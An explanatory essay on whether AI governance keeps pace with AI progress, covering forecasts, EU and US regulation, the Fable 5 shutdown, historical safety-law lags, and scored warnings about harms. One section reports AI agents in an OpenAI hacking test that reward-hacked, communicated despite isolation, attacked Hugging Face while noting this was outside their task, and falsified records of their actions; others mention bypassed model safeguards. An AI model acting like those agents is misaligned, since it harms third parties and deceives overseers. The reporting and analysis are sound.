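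These are good reasons to distrust a forecast that human-level AI will arrive in a particular year. They are weaker reasons to doubt the finding that people underestimated progress, because the forecasters knew which benchmark they were predicting and could have taken into account that companies would train their models to do well on it.

Combining tests can also reduce some of the problems with single ones. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts many benchmarks on one scale. Each year, the best models improve on this scale by about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the trend from September 2024 would have slightly underestimated later progress. Most human forecasters made much larger errors, which suggests that many of them would have done better by extending the trend.

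The best reply to the sceptic is evidence from outside the benchmarks. No company could have trained a model on the answer to an open mathematical problem, because nobody knew the answer. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that the share of new mathematics preprints acknowledging the use of AI rose from 4% in April 2026 to 25% in August, with 6% crediting it with a substantial contribution to the research. Customers are also spending more on AI than even enthusiasts predicted. That spending can reflect fashion as well as usefulness, but it is hard to explain by training for tests.

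The evidence on ordinary work is less clear. METR's time horizons are mostly about software, and Epoch AI notes that even the benchmarks meant to resemble AI research consist of tidy tasks with quick feedback, whereas real research involves millions of lines of code. Estimates of how much AI speeds up programmers vary widely. The August update on *AI 2027* cites a METR study that found programmers worked 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast with AI, and an April 2026 internal survey in which Anthropic's staff estimated about 4 times. METR thinks its figure is too low, because people who found AI useful were less willing to take part. Anthropic's staff probably overestimate how much their own product helps. In the update, one author settles on 2 times, with a wide margin of error.

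The sceptic is right that a score of 94% on FrontierMath does not mean a model can do 94% of a mathematician's work, and that nobody can predict the date of human-level AI from a chart. The heads of AI companies expect it between 2026 and 2029. In spring 2026 the median LEAP expert gave an 80% chance that it will arrive before 2100 and, if it does, put the midpoint of the likely dates at 2050.

Most forecasters whose numerical forecasts have been checked underestimated AI's capabilities, although a few famous predictions overstated them. The speed premise therefore holds for the years up to 2026. It is only one of four premises, and rapid progress need not do damage. Most forecasters also correctly predicted that AI would have no large effect on GDP or employment by now.

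## Is governance falling behind?

Rapid progress supports the worry only if institutions adapt more slowly. People often try to test this by counting laws. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) cites a tracker that lists more than 150 AI bills from one two-year US Congress, most of which never became law.

Counting only the laws that pass is hardly better. In July 2026 the European Union (EU) adopted an AI regulation best known for postponing parts of an older one, and a tally would count it as an additional law. A tally would leave out what the US government did in June, when it forced a company to withdraw two leading AI models without any new law. It also doesn't measure whether anyone can enforce the laws. Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, warn that a law requiring audits creates only the appearance of oversight if the government has nobody who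 can evaluate the audits.

### Four yardsticks

These yardsticks come closer to measuring the governance gap:

1. The time from a new capability to a binding rule about it.
2. The share of serious incidents that a regulator learns of in time to act.
3. The number of skilled official evaluators, and their access to the models.
4. The time it takes to correct a mistake, whether in an AI system or in a rule.

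The time it takes to get a binding rule depends on which event you count from. In June 2019, an app called DeepNude turned photographs of clothed women into fake nudes. An EU ban on AI systems that make such images without consent has applied since 2 December 2026, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). That is a lag of seven and a half years, but it is eleven months if you count from around the start of 2026, when users of the chatbot Grok made so many of these images that they caused an international scandal.

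The share of incidents a regulator knows about is harder to measure, because nobody knows how many it has missed. Ecologists have the same problem when they count fish, and their method would work here too. Suppose a regulator's files contain 40 serious incidents from one year, journalists have independently found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The regulator knew about 12 of the journalists' 30, or 40%. If it also knew about 40% of the rest, there were about 100 incidents in total. If spectacular incidents tend to reach both lists, this method overestimates the share the regulator knows about.

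Such a calculation requires a regulator that receives reports. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI, a legal research organisation, thinks voluntary reports from AI companies are not enough and wants reporting to be mandatory and regulators to have the power to investigate.

To test a model properly, an office needs both staff who can run the tests and more access than ordinary customers have. Without that access, even a hundred engineers will learn little about the model.

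The time to correct a mistake is probably the most important of the four, because a society that corrects mistakes quickly can make its rules late without serious harm. It is also the hardest to measure before something goes wrong.

### Europe's moving deadlines

The European Commission proposed the EU's AI Act in April 2021. ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, while lawmakers were still negotiating the act, and they added duties for companies that make general-purpose models. The act entered into force on 1 August 2024, but its duties begin in stages. The Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now puts the last main stage in August 2028, more than seven years after the proposal.

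The duties for makers of general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission has been able to fine them since 2 August 2026, 44 months after ChatGPT appeared. The length of the software tasks that AI can do has doubled every seven months on average since 2019. At that rate, it would grow about 78-fold in 44 months.

The powers that took effect in August are considerable. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order companies to reduce a risk, and fine them up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide yearly turnover, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of $65 billion, roughly the yearly rate Anthropic had reached by September, 3% is almost $2 billion. Companies must also tell the Commission when they know they are developing one of the most advanced models, so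 officials can learn about the model before it launches.

The European Union has delayed its rules for high-risk uses of AI, such as sorting job applications or assessing creditworthiness. Most of these rules were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but six days earlier *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force and moved them to December 2027. Rules for AI in products such as toys and medical devices will now apply from August 2028. When the European Commission proposed the change, it explained that member states had been late in naming the authorities that would enforce the rules, and that the technical standards companies needed were not ready. This is direct evidence for the lag premise, because the law was passed before the authorities and standards needed to apply it were in place.

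The delay has not satisfied people who think the act goes too far, either. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (Raposo, 2026) argues that the act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels has only gained time by changing little except the dates. Legal 500 considers "postponement" an incomplete description, because the Omnibus also gave the AI Office inspection powers and added new prohibitions.

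Europe at least corrected the law's timetable faster than it had written the law. The Commission proposed the Omnibus in November 2025, and it was in force eight months later, whereas the original act had taken more than three years.

### State laws and a federal order

American states have moved faster, partly because their laws require less. California's SB 53 took effect three months after the governor signed it. It requires large developers to publish how they manage serious risks and to report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act will require incident reports within 72 hours. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, as the law firm Morrison Foerster noted in July 2026.

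In December 2026 the main measures stand as follows:

| Measure | Adopted | Applies from | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | 2024 | August 2025, with fines from August 2026 | document the model; for the most advanced, assess and reduce serious risks |
| EU AI Act, high-risk uses | 2024 | December 2027 or August 2028 | manage risks, keep records, allow human oversight |
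| California SB 53 | September 2025 | January 2026 | publish a safety framework, report incidents, protect whistleblowers |
| New York RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours |
| Illinois SB 315 | July 2026 | January 2027, with audits from 2028 | yearly independent audits |
| US executive order 14409 | June 2026 | August 2026 | none; developers may offer the government early access |

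Fifteen days is a long time to allow for reporting that an AI agent is breaking into other people's computers, though it is reasonable for a fault in slow-moving software. The penalties are also small. New York can fine a company up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers, a payments news site. A company with yearly revenue of $65 billion takes in that much about every eight minutes.

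President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026 imposes no duties on developers and expressly rules out a mandatory licence. It told federal agencies to set up a voluntary framework under which companies let the government examine their most advanced models for up to 30 days before release. An earlier draft had allowed 90 days, according to Fenwick's *What the New AI Executive Order Means for Businesses That Use AI*. A classified test determines which models qualify.

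### Nineteen days in June

Ten days later, on 12 June, the government took a much more drastic step against Fable 5, a model Anthropic had released on 9 June. An export control order barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's own employees, from Fable 5 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for everybody. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

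The order followed reports that researchers at Amazon had found a way around the safeguards that stop Fable 5 from doing certain cybersecurity work. Anthropic replied that the demonstration had revealed only a few minor, already known software flaws that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. The Commerce Department lifted the order after Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious use. Fable 5 returned on 1 July, nineteen days after the shutdown.

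On 26 June OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, and the administration approved a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* concludes that the framework is voluntary in name only. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) reaches much the same conclusion.

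These events show that governments can act quickly on AI. The government issued a binding order three days after a model's release, and the order took effect within hours. If the order was a mistake, the government corrected it in less than three weeks.

#### Does speed without published rules count as governing?

The government never published the order. It finished the voluntary framework in August and kept that secret too. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), published in the legal publication Lawfare, said that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covers or who may read it. By early November the administration was still refusing to release the framework, The Information reported.

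In *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, De Mooy (2026) separates a governance process from mere discretion by asking whether the government publishes its thresholds, keeps to time limits, explains its decisions and answers for them. The June order meets none of these conditions. Anthropic could not have known that it would lose two products over a narrow gap in its safeguards, and other companies still can't tell what would make them lose theirs. Secrecy also makes favouritism easy, because an administration could hold back one company's model and release a competitor's, and nobody outside could check the reason.

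There is a case for some secrecy. A government that publicly described a dangerous bypass would teach it to criminals, and in an emergency officials may have to act before they can explain. De Mooy accepts that reviewing powerful models before release is reasonable. But she points out that export rules have long made public how strong encryption must be for them to apply, while the government has kept its methods of assessing it classified. Under the Atlantic Council's proposal, officials could suspend a model immediately in an emergency if they sent Congress a written finding of broad, ongoing harm within 48 hours. The suspension would lapse after 30 days unless they produced new evidence.

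The June order is therefore good evidence that the US government can stop a model, but it gives little evidence that the government can understand one. Anthropic had an obvious interest in calling the danger minor, but the government gave the public no evidence to the contrary. The official body best placed to judge, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tests advanced models under agreements with their developers. The center has no authority to restrict a model, and the Atlantic Council describes it as underfunded and without a confirmed director.

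The order also worked only because Anthropic runs its models on computers it controls. If a developer publishes a model's weights, the numbers that encode what it has learned, anyone can keep a copy. No later order can recall every copy, so a mistake may be impossible to correct. The federal framework leaves out such open models, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), and some of the most advanced come from Chinese companies that the US government cannot command.

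### Cars, medicines and aircraft

Long delays are common in the history of safety law. These are the American dates:

| Technology | Wide use | First serious national safety law | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | about 1920 | 1966: safety standards for new vehicles | 46 years |
| Medicines | by the 1860s | 1938: evidence of safety before sale | over 70 years |
| Passenger aircraft | about 1930 | 1926: licences for pilots, inspection of aircraft | none; the law came first |

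The table uses the date of the first national law that required manufacturers or operators to meet a safety standard. Other dates are defensible. States were licensing drivers long before 1966, and a federal law of 1906 punished false labels on medicines.

Earlier safety standards for cars would probably have saved many more lives. The millionth American traffic death came around the end of 1951, fifteen years before the federal law. Roads and drivers did improve before Congress acted, and deaths per mile fell by about three-quarters between 1921 and 1966. But the government's road safety agency later estimated that seat belts, airbags and other safety technology saved more than 600,000 lives between 1960 and 2012.

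Congress acted on medicines only after a disaster. In 1937 a Tennessee company dissolved a new antibacterial drug in a poisonous solvent and sold it without testing its safety. The mixture killed more than 100 people, many of them children, and Congress passed the 1938 law within a year. In 1962, after thalidomide, another law, co-sponsored by Estes Kefauver, the senator who had investigated comic books, required companies to show that their medicines work.

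Aviation is the exception. Airlines carried only a few thousand Americans in 1926, and the industry itself asked for federal rules because it thought the public would not fly without them. Some AI companies also ask for rules, but they already have hundreds of millions of customers.

Society could survive the long delays because no single crash or bad batch of medicine could kill a large part of the population, and people learned something about the danger from each one. The delays were still intolerable for the victims. The damage done during a delay also depends on how fast the harm grows. If a technology does one unit of harm every year, a five-year delay allows five units. If the harm starts at one unit and doubles every year, the same delay allows 1 + 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 = 31 units, more than half of them in the last year. A delay that was bearable for cars could therefore be much worse for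 a technology whose harms grow as fast as its abilities.

Some uses of AI do resemble cars. A biased hiring program harms people one at a time, and a regulator can study the cases and correct the fault. But a rule like the one for medicines would be hard to apply to AI. Just Security, a forum on law and security, points out that a drug is a fixed compound with a known formula, while an AI model's behavior changes with later training, what users type and which other systems it can reach.

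### The argument that diffusion leaves time

All these comparisons assume that a delay in making rules is dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) dispute this in *AI as Normal Technology*, comparing AI with electricity and the internet, which transformed society gradually. They argue that AI affects society only as fast as people adopt it, so the delay should not be measured from when a laboratory announces a new capability.

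They divide the process into the invention of a method, innovation in products, adoption by users, and adaptation by organisations and lawmakers. Each stage has its own speed limit, and faster invention does not remove the limits on the other stages.

Electricity is their main precedent. Thomas Edison opened his first central power station in 1882, but American factories gained little from electric power for almost forty years. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with one large electric motor and changed nothing else. The big gains came when they rebuilt their factories around many small motors, which required new buildings, new layouts and workers with new skills.

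Safety concerns further slow the spread of AI in fields where mistakes can cause serious harm. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a program meant to warn hospitals of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It looked accurate in its maker's tests, but outside researchers found that it missed two-thirds of cases. Failures like this make hospitals cautious about the next program. People can also adopt AI without relying on it much. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but its use accounted for between 0.5% and 3.5% of working hours.

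In slides for a talk on the same argument, Narayanan says AI's transformative effects will unfold "over decades". If he is right, a law that arrives four years after ChatGPT is early, and governments would have time to see which harms appear and write rules for those. They would do better to help society absorb shocks and use AI well than to rush out laws against dangers nobody has seen.

The economic evidence so far mostly supports them, since AI has had no large effect on GDP or employment, but their argument has gaps.

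#### Harms that need no wide adoption

Narayanan and Kapoor concede that attackers do not have to wait for diffusion. Mythos, an earlier Anthropic model, exposed tens of thousands of software vulnerabilities, according to Built In's *Trump's AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*. If attackers can exploit such flaws before anyone repairs them, slow adoption in the rest of the economy gives no protection. It can even make things worse, because hospitals and water companies that are slow to adopt AI will also be slow to use it for defence. The defences against misuse on which Narayanan and Kapoor rely therefore have to be ready soon after the capability appears.

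Their argument also gives no reason to delay laws against harms that have already spread. A review in Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, makes this point about deepfakes, misinformation and lost jobs. Their own paper includes another example, the sepsis program, which hundreds of hospitals were using before outsiders found how badly it worked.

#### AI that speeds up its own spread

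Unlike electric motors, which could not redesign a factory, AI agents can do some of the tasks that make adoption slow, such as writing the software that connects them to a company's records, translating old programs and training staff. A company can also release a new model to the people already using its old one. When the government ordered Anthropic to restrict Fable 5, three days after its release, the company said the model was deployed to "hundreds of millions of people", more than any car or medicine has reached in its first week.

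Narayanan and Kapoor can reply that deployment is not the same as diffusion. Most of those people presumably used Fable 5 for whatever they had been doing with its predecessor. Trust, habits and legal responsibility still change at a human pace, and a hospital's ethics committee does not meet more often because the software has improved.

But diffusion can be fast where these obstacles are weak. Mathematicians took up AI within months in 2026. They can check a proof themselves and need nobody's permission to try a new tool. The same is largely true of programmers, so "decades" may be right for hospitals but far too long for software.

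A gradual start also does not guarantee that AI's effects will stay gradual. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, the blogger oliviahelens accepts that the effects may arrive gradually at first but denies that this makes AI continuous with past technologies. Even if change is slow, the extra time helps only if institutions use it. The EU had more than five years between proposing its rules for high-risk systems and the original deadline, but it still lacked the standards and some of the authorities it needed.

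### The argument that general law is enough

Some legal scholars go further and deny that the law has to keep up. Dickinson sees the urge to pass a special law for AI as the latest in a long series of panics that ended in legislation. The first was over the printing press, when the Church and the English Crown demanded approval of books before publication, and a later one was over the lift.

He gives several reasons to expect such laws to be bad. Legislators have to guess how a technology will develop. Large companies have the most to gain from shaping the rules and the most money to spend on doing so, while small competitors may be unable to comply. For example, after Mississippi required social media companies to check their users' ages, the small network Bluesky stopped operating in the state. Outdated rules also survive because agencies find it so laborious to revise them.

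Dickinson and Frazier apply this to AI. RAISE and an earlier California bill, SB 1047, treated the computing power used to train a model as a sign of danger. As computing gets cheaper, a threshold meant for a few giant models will cover many ordinary ones. A bad rule in one large state can also affect the whole country. Manufacturers across the United States followed California's fire-safety rule for furniture, which put potentially toxic flame retardants in homes nationwide.

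Courts already have general principles that apply to any technology. If a chatbot publishes a damaging falsehood about someone, a judge can ask whether its maker is liable for defamation. If an autonomous machine injures a person, the judge can ask whether the design was defective or the operator was careless. The duty of reasonable care has applied to AI since the first system went on sale. On this view, binding rules cover a new capability immediately, so the wait for the first AI-specific law is the wrong measure of delay.

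The history of the car gives this argument some support. In 1916, when the Model T was only eight years old, New York's highest court held Buick responsible for injuries to a driver whose wheel had collapsed, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The court needed no new statute, and it acted fifty years before Congress did. But general law took half a century longer to cover designs that made collisions more dangerous, such as steering columns that crushed drivers' chests. As late as 1966, a federal appeals court held that General Motors had no duty to build a car that would protect people in a collision.

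Dickinson's example of the lift also partly weakens his argument. As he reports, early freight lifts often failed catastrophically, so people had good reason to be afraid. Lifts have since had an excellent safety record under detailed rules and inspections. Engineering may have contributed more to that record than the rules did, but the record doesn't show that the rules were an overreaction.

AI creates two further difficulties for general law. Someone who sues has to show what went wrong, but the European Commission's *AI Act* page says it is often impossible to find out why an AI system made a particular decision. A rejected job applicant may also not suspect that a program treated her unfairly. The Commission therefore considers existing law helpful but insufficient. Dickinson and Frazier reply that courts have dealt with complicated machines before and can ease the burden of proof when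 evidence is unusually hard to get.

The other difficulty is that a company cannot pay for damage beyond what it owns. The economist Steven Shavell analysed this as the "judgment proof problem" in 1986. Suppose a company worth $10 billion runs a 1% risk of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $100 million, because it cannot lose more than it is worth. If it considered only its own money, it would refuse to spend $200 million to remove the risk, although doing so would prevent expected damage of fifty times that amount. Compulsory insurance could narrow the gap, but that would itself need a statute.

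Dickinson and Frazier call AI's risks real, and they accept narrow, temporary laws where a danger is new and affects a whole system. They recommend sunset clauses, under which a law expires unless evidence justifies renewing it, and sunrise clauses, under which a law takes effect only when the government has the experts and tests to enforce it. A sunrise clause would have spared Europe its embarrassment over the missing standards, but a government could also use one to avoid regulating for as long as it failed to hire those experts. The Omnibus sets fixed dates instead, so the rules for high-risk uses will apply in December 2027 whether or not the standards are ready.

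## Have the harms that people warned of arrived?

Most forecasters underestimated AI's capabilities, but the harm premise is about damage. People have been predicting damage from AI for long enough that some of their deadlines have passed. A warning is a hit if the predicted event happened by the date given, a miss if the date passed without it, and too early if the event is happening more slowly than predicted. Nobody can score a warning that named no date or one about a harm that nobody measures. The warnings below are famous, not a random sample, so the share of hits among them is not a base rate for new warnings.

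### Fake text and fake candidates

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that could continue any passage of text, but withheld the full version because it feared that people would use it to mass-produce deceptive writing. It released larger versions over the next nine months and published the full model in November, reporting no strong evidence of misuse. OpenAI had given no date or probability, so its warning can't be scored strictly, but no flood of propaganda followed, and the fear about GPT-2 itself proved unfounded. The warning fit later models better. By the end of 2022, ChatGPT could write fluent text on almost any subject for anyone who asked.

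The fear returned before the 2024 elections. That January, the World Economic Forum ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most severe risk of the next two years and said that AI was amplifying them. Kapoor and Narayanan tested this fear in *We Looked at 78 Election Deepfakes*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. They examined all 78 cases in WIRED magazine's database of AI use in that year's elections worldwide. For each case, they judged whether somebody had meant to deceive and, if so, estimated what a similar fake would have cost without AI.

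In 39 of the 78 cases, they found no intent to deceive. A Californian candidate who had lost his voice to laryngitis, for example, openly used a cloned voice to talk to voters. The other 39 cases included four financial scams. A photo editor, video editor or voice actor could have produced any of these 39 for a few hundred dollars at most, and one supposed deepfake turned out to show a hired actor. In the American election, the News Literacy Project found seven times as many "cheap fakes", such as slowed-down or misleadingly cut videos, as AI-generated ones.

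The study has limits, and Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge some of them in its notes. The database may be missing many entries, although a similar list by the German Marshall Fund had only 133 and covered a longer period. Neither list would include a fake that nobody detected. The study also did not measure whether any of the fakes changed a vote. The cost estimate barely accounts for volume. Ten thousand fakes at $300 each would cost $3 million without AI and very little with it, so AI could still matter to someone who wanted that many. Kapoor and Narayanan deserve credit for predicting before the elections that AI would cause no misinformation apocalypse, but in this study they were judging their own prediction.

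They explain the result by demand, arguing that people seek out falsehoods that suit their existing views and that making more falsehoods does not make more people receptive to them. *Generative Propaganda* (2025) attributes it instead to political consultants and influencers keeping their use of AI obvious or flattering to avoid legal trouble and damage to their reputations. The two explanations lead to different expectations, because fear of the law protects voters only while somebody enforces it.

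So the warning about elections did not come true in 2024, but deepfakes were already hurting people in another way. In 2019 the security company Deeptrace found that 96% of deepfake videos online were pornography made without the subject's consent. Such a video can humiliate a woman even if every viewer knows it is fake. The election warnings were about deceived voters, so they would not have covered this harm even if they had been right about AI's abilities.

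### The radiologists

In 2016, Hinton forecast that AI would outperform radiologists within five years, though The New Republic quotes him as adding, "It might be 10 years". Both deadlines have now passed.

American hospitals are now short of radiologists. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete* that their average salary reached $571,000 in 2025 and that employers were advertising 7,469 posts in May 2026. Besides reading scans, radiologists consult with other doctors, monitor patients and carry out procedures. The public insurance programmes Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed physician makes the final reading, so hospitals would still need radiologists even if the software were perfect.

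Hinton explained his mistake in an interview, Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists* (2026). He had based his picture of the profession on a former student who disliked company and only read scans. He had also overlooked how much demand would grow. When AI makes reading a scan cheaper, doctors order more scans. Radiology caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. With 25% more scans, a hospital needs fewer hours of scan reading only if AI cuts the radiologist's time per scan by more than 20% (1.25 × 0.8 = 1).

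He still expects AI to read nearly all scans eventually, and calls himself "way early". That is a fair description of his claim about reading scans, since radiologists now use many approved AI systems. But if hospitals had followed his advice to stop training radiologists, today's shortage would be worse.

In the same interview he predicted that AI will replace all call centre staff, a claim that is easier to check, though he again gave no date. He thinks demand for call centres is not elastic, because cheaper calls would not make customers complain much more often.

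### Mass job loss

In May 2025 Amodei warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs within one to five years. That period runs until 2030, so it is too soon to judge the warning. Even then it will be hard to judge, because he said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability. Quiroz-Gutierrez notes that Amodei has more recently argued that AI may also transform and expand some kinds of work.

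The data so far show little sign of the predicted job losses. In early 2026, the economist Luis Garicano, interviewed in Persuasion's *Luis Garicano on the Economics of Artificial Intelligence*, looked at the three groups that people expected AI to hit hardest. Translation work had not dropped, official American figures showed little change in the number of customer service agents, and there was no big fall in the number of programmers. Even so, Garicano thinks AI may matter as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

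Other figures look more alarming but are small relative to the economy. By July 2026, American employers had linked 88,000 layoffs to AI. They lay off or dismiss roughly 1.7 million people in an ordinary month, so this is less than two days' worth. Rogers (2026), in *Here's why I'm still not panicking about AI, 88,000 layoffs later*, blames the weak job market on hype rather than AI. That distinction matters for forecasting what AI can do, but workers dismissed because a manager overrated a chatbot have still lost their jobs. In February 2026 the United States lost 92,000 jobs, according to Mint's *Yes, AI will impact jobs. No, you don’t need to panic*. This was less than 0.1% of the total, and we can't determine the cause from one bad month.

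The most worrying numbers concern young people. *Youth Job Loss to AI is Overblown*, an article in the Harvard Salient, a student paper, argues against panic but reports that unemployment among recent graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, such as computer science, has risen by five percentage points since ChatGPT appeared, while their pay has fallen by 13%. AI may be part of the reason, but ChatGPT arrived just as interest rates were rising and technology companies were ending a hiring boom, and comparing dates can't separate these causes.

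If AI were replacing workers on a mass scale, the effect should appear in productivity statistics as well as in unemployment. If AI replaced 5% of all workers and the economy produced as much as before, output per worker would rise by about 5%. No rise of that size has appeared. The newsletter article *The pause before the gale* quotes a Morgan Stanley forecast that AI will add a little over 0.4 percentage points to American economic growth in 2026 and 2027. That would be a large contribution from one technology, but far from an upheaval.

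The deadline for another of Hinton's predictions is this month. Ma (2025), in *‘Godfather of AI’ Geoffrey Hinton predicts 2026 will see the technology get*, reports that Hinton expected AI to gain the ability to replace many other jobs in 2026. He could be right even if no one lost a job, since employers may keep workers whom AI could replace.

### Help with biological weapons

In July 2023 Amodei told a US Senate committee that, on current trends, AI systems might enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks in two to three years, which meant between mid-2025 and mid-2026. Nobody is known to have carried out such an attack with AI's help, but such attacks are so rare that this is weak evidence against his warning. Researchers have instead measured how much AI helps beginners with harmless versions of the work involved.

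Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, describe the largest public trial in a real laboratory. In the summer of 2025 they randomly assigned 153 people with little or no laboratory experience to use either the internet alone or the internet and the leading AI models, with the companies' safety filters switched off. For eight weeks the participants worked alone on tasks resembling the steps needed to produce a virus. Their only training was in laboratory safety and, before the groups were formed, in how to use AI.

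Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the three core tasks, as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group reached somewhat more of the intermediate steps, and 69% of its members grew cells successfully, compared with 55% of the others. But both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model.

The result surprised most of the experts and superforecasters who had tried to predict it, according to METR (2026), one of whose researchers helped to run the trial. The median forecaster had expected 27% of the AI group to finish and 12% of the other group. Several people then lowered their estimates of the risk, but the result did not justify lowering them far. Only nine people finished, so the data are compatible with a beginner who uses AI being anywhere from 0.25 to 2.6 times as likely to finish as one who doesn't.

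Tests on computers gave very different results. Zhang (2026) reports in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four sets of problems that had expert scores. Almost 90% said they had little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

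AI can supply much of the knowledge, but in 2025 it could not supply the practical skill. METR warns against generalising too far from the laboratory trial. Four new leading models came out while it was running, and many participants never learned to use AI well; 40% of them never showed it a picture of their work. The trial also tested only beginners. A trained biologist, who already has the practical skill, might gain more from the same advice, but METR expects trials with experts to be much harder to run. Amodei's warning was too early for beginners using the models of mid-2025, but whether it holds for experts or for the models of 2026 is still an open question.

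### Cyberattacks

In January 2024 Britain's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make cyberattacks more frequent and more damaging over the next two years. The prediction about frequency looks right, since the agency counted 204 nationally significant attacks in the year to August 2025, up from 89 the year before. But the count doesn't show how many attackers used AI, or how many of the attacks would have happened without it.

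There is better evidence that AI can do the work of a cyberattack than that it has caused the predicted damage. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used its Claude model against about thirty organisations and broken into a few of them. Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80% to 90% of the work. In *AI #191*, the blogger Zvi called one day in October 2026 probably the worst in the history of cybersecurity, because of a critical flaw in PHP, a programming language behind many websites, and several unrelated incidents. He did not show that AI had caused any of them. Until investigators routinely record whether attackers used AI, no one can tell whether the prediction about damage has come true.

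### The agents that attacked Hugging Face

Researchers have warned for at least a decade that an AI system might pursue a goal in ways its makers never intended. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper co-written by Amodei, discussed "reward hacking", in which a system finds a way to score well without doing the task. The standard example from that year was a program that went in circles to collect points in a boat-racing game and never finished the race. Researchers gave no date in these warnings, but by July 2026 the behaviour had spread far beyond that game.

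That month OpenAI was running its own test of how well its models could hack, and Hugging Face was a victim. The two companies worked together only on the response, as the July statement by OpenAI (2026) shows. Some news reports wrongly describe the test as a joint project.

METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research found when they investigated at OpenAI's offices. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work in isolation. About 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many were stuck on tasks that the test's designers had unintentionally made impossible, so they looked for ways to get a passing score anyway. They divided up the work, and some gave up their own chance of passing to gather information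 for the rest.

About 700 agents went on to attack Hugging Face. The attack seems to have been aimed mainly at finding out how the test was scored, and only secondarily at finding answers. Agents wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their assigned task, and joined in anyway. Of 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for some hours beforehand, more than 90% took part. Some also learned to falsify the records of their own actions. METR found such falsification in about 7% of the records it examined, all of it on a small scale.

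According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the attack did not even improve the agents' scores, because they were trying to get around a check that OpenAI's version of the test did not contain.

The known harm was modest. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the intruders reached a limited set of internal datasets and several of the company's credentials, but that the company found no tampering with its public models and datasets. Hugging Face rebuilt the affected machines and advised users to replace their access keys. The agents also reached other outside companies' systems, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), and broke into part of OpenAI's own research network. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

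These statements about harm come from the companies involved, which have reason to play the harm down. METR agreed not to assess how far the break-in went. Its researchers had six days on site, and the records were so long that they had to rely on AI to read most of them. OpenAI could also remove confidential material from their report, though the researchers state that the report notes any removal important to their conclusions.

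The test was unusual because OpenAI had asked its agents to hack and had reduced their safeguards. The agents were also pursuing a test score rather than trying to do damage. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent he studied "wasn't trying to break things". But the researchers who warned about reward hacking never assumed that a system needed malice to do harm. They correctly predicted the behaviour, though the damage so far has been small.

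In this case, the governance gap was inside the company that had built the system, and it arose before any regulator could have been involved. One of OpenAI's teams noticed in late May that agents were leaving messages for one another, but the managers who dealt with a related fault in July did not know how much this mattered. Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July without knowing whose agents were responsible. OpenAI's own alarm went off on 19 July, and the company made the connection the next day.

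### What AI can do and what people suffer

People in the AI industry often ask for trust because their forecasts have been right. In November 2026 the political writer Richard Hanania replied by separating two kinds of forecast, a distinction that fits much of this record. He argues that those who said AI would improve very fast have clearly been correct, but those who said it would transform the world have so far not been, which becomes more puzzling the faster AI improves. "Where is the growth? The job loss?" he asks. Optimists who predicted growth face this question as much as pessimists who predicted job loss.

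Splitting each warning along his line gives this ledger:

| Warning | Deadline | What AI can do | What people suffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI on GPT-2, 2019 | none | came true with later models | no flood of propaganda from GPT-2 |
| World Economic Forum on disinformation, 2024 | January 2026 | hit | miss for the 2024 elections |
| Hinton on radiologists, 2016 | 2021, or 2026 at the latest | too early | miss |
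| Amodei on entry-level jobs, 2025 | 2030 | not yet due | not yet due; little sign so far |
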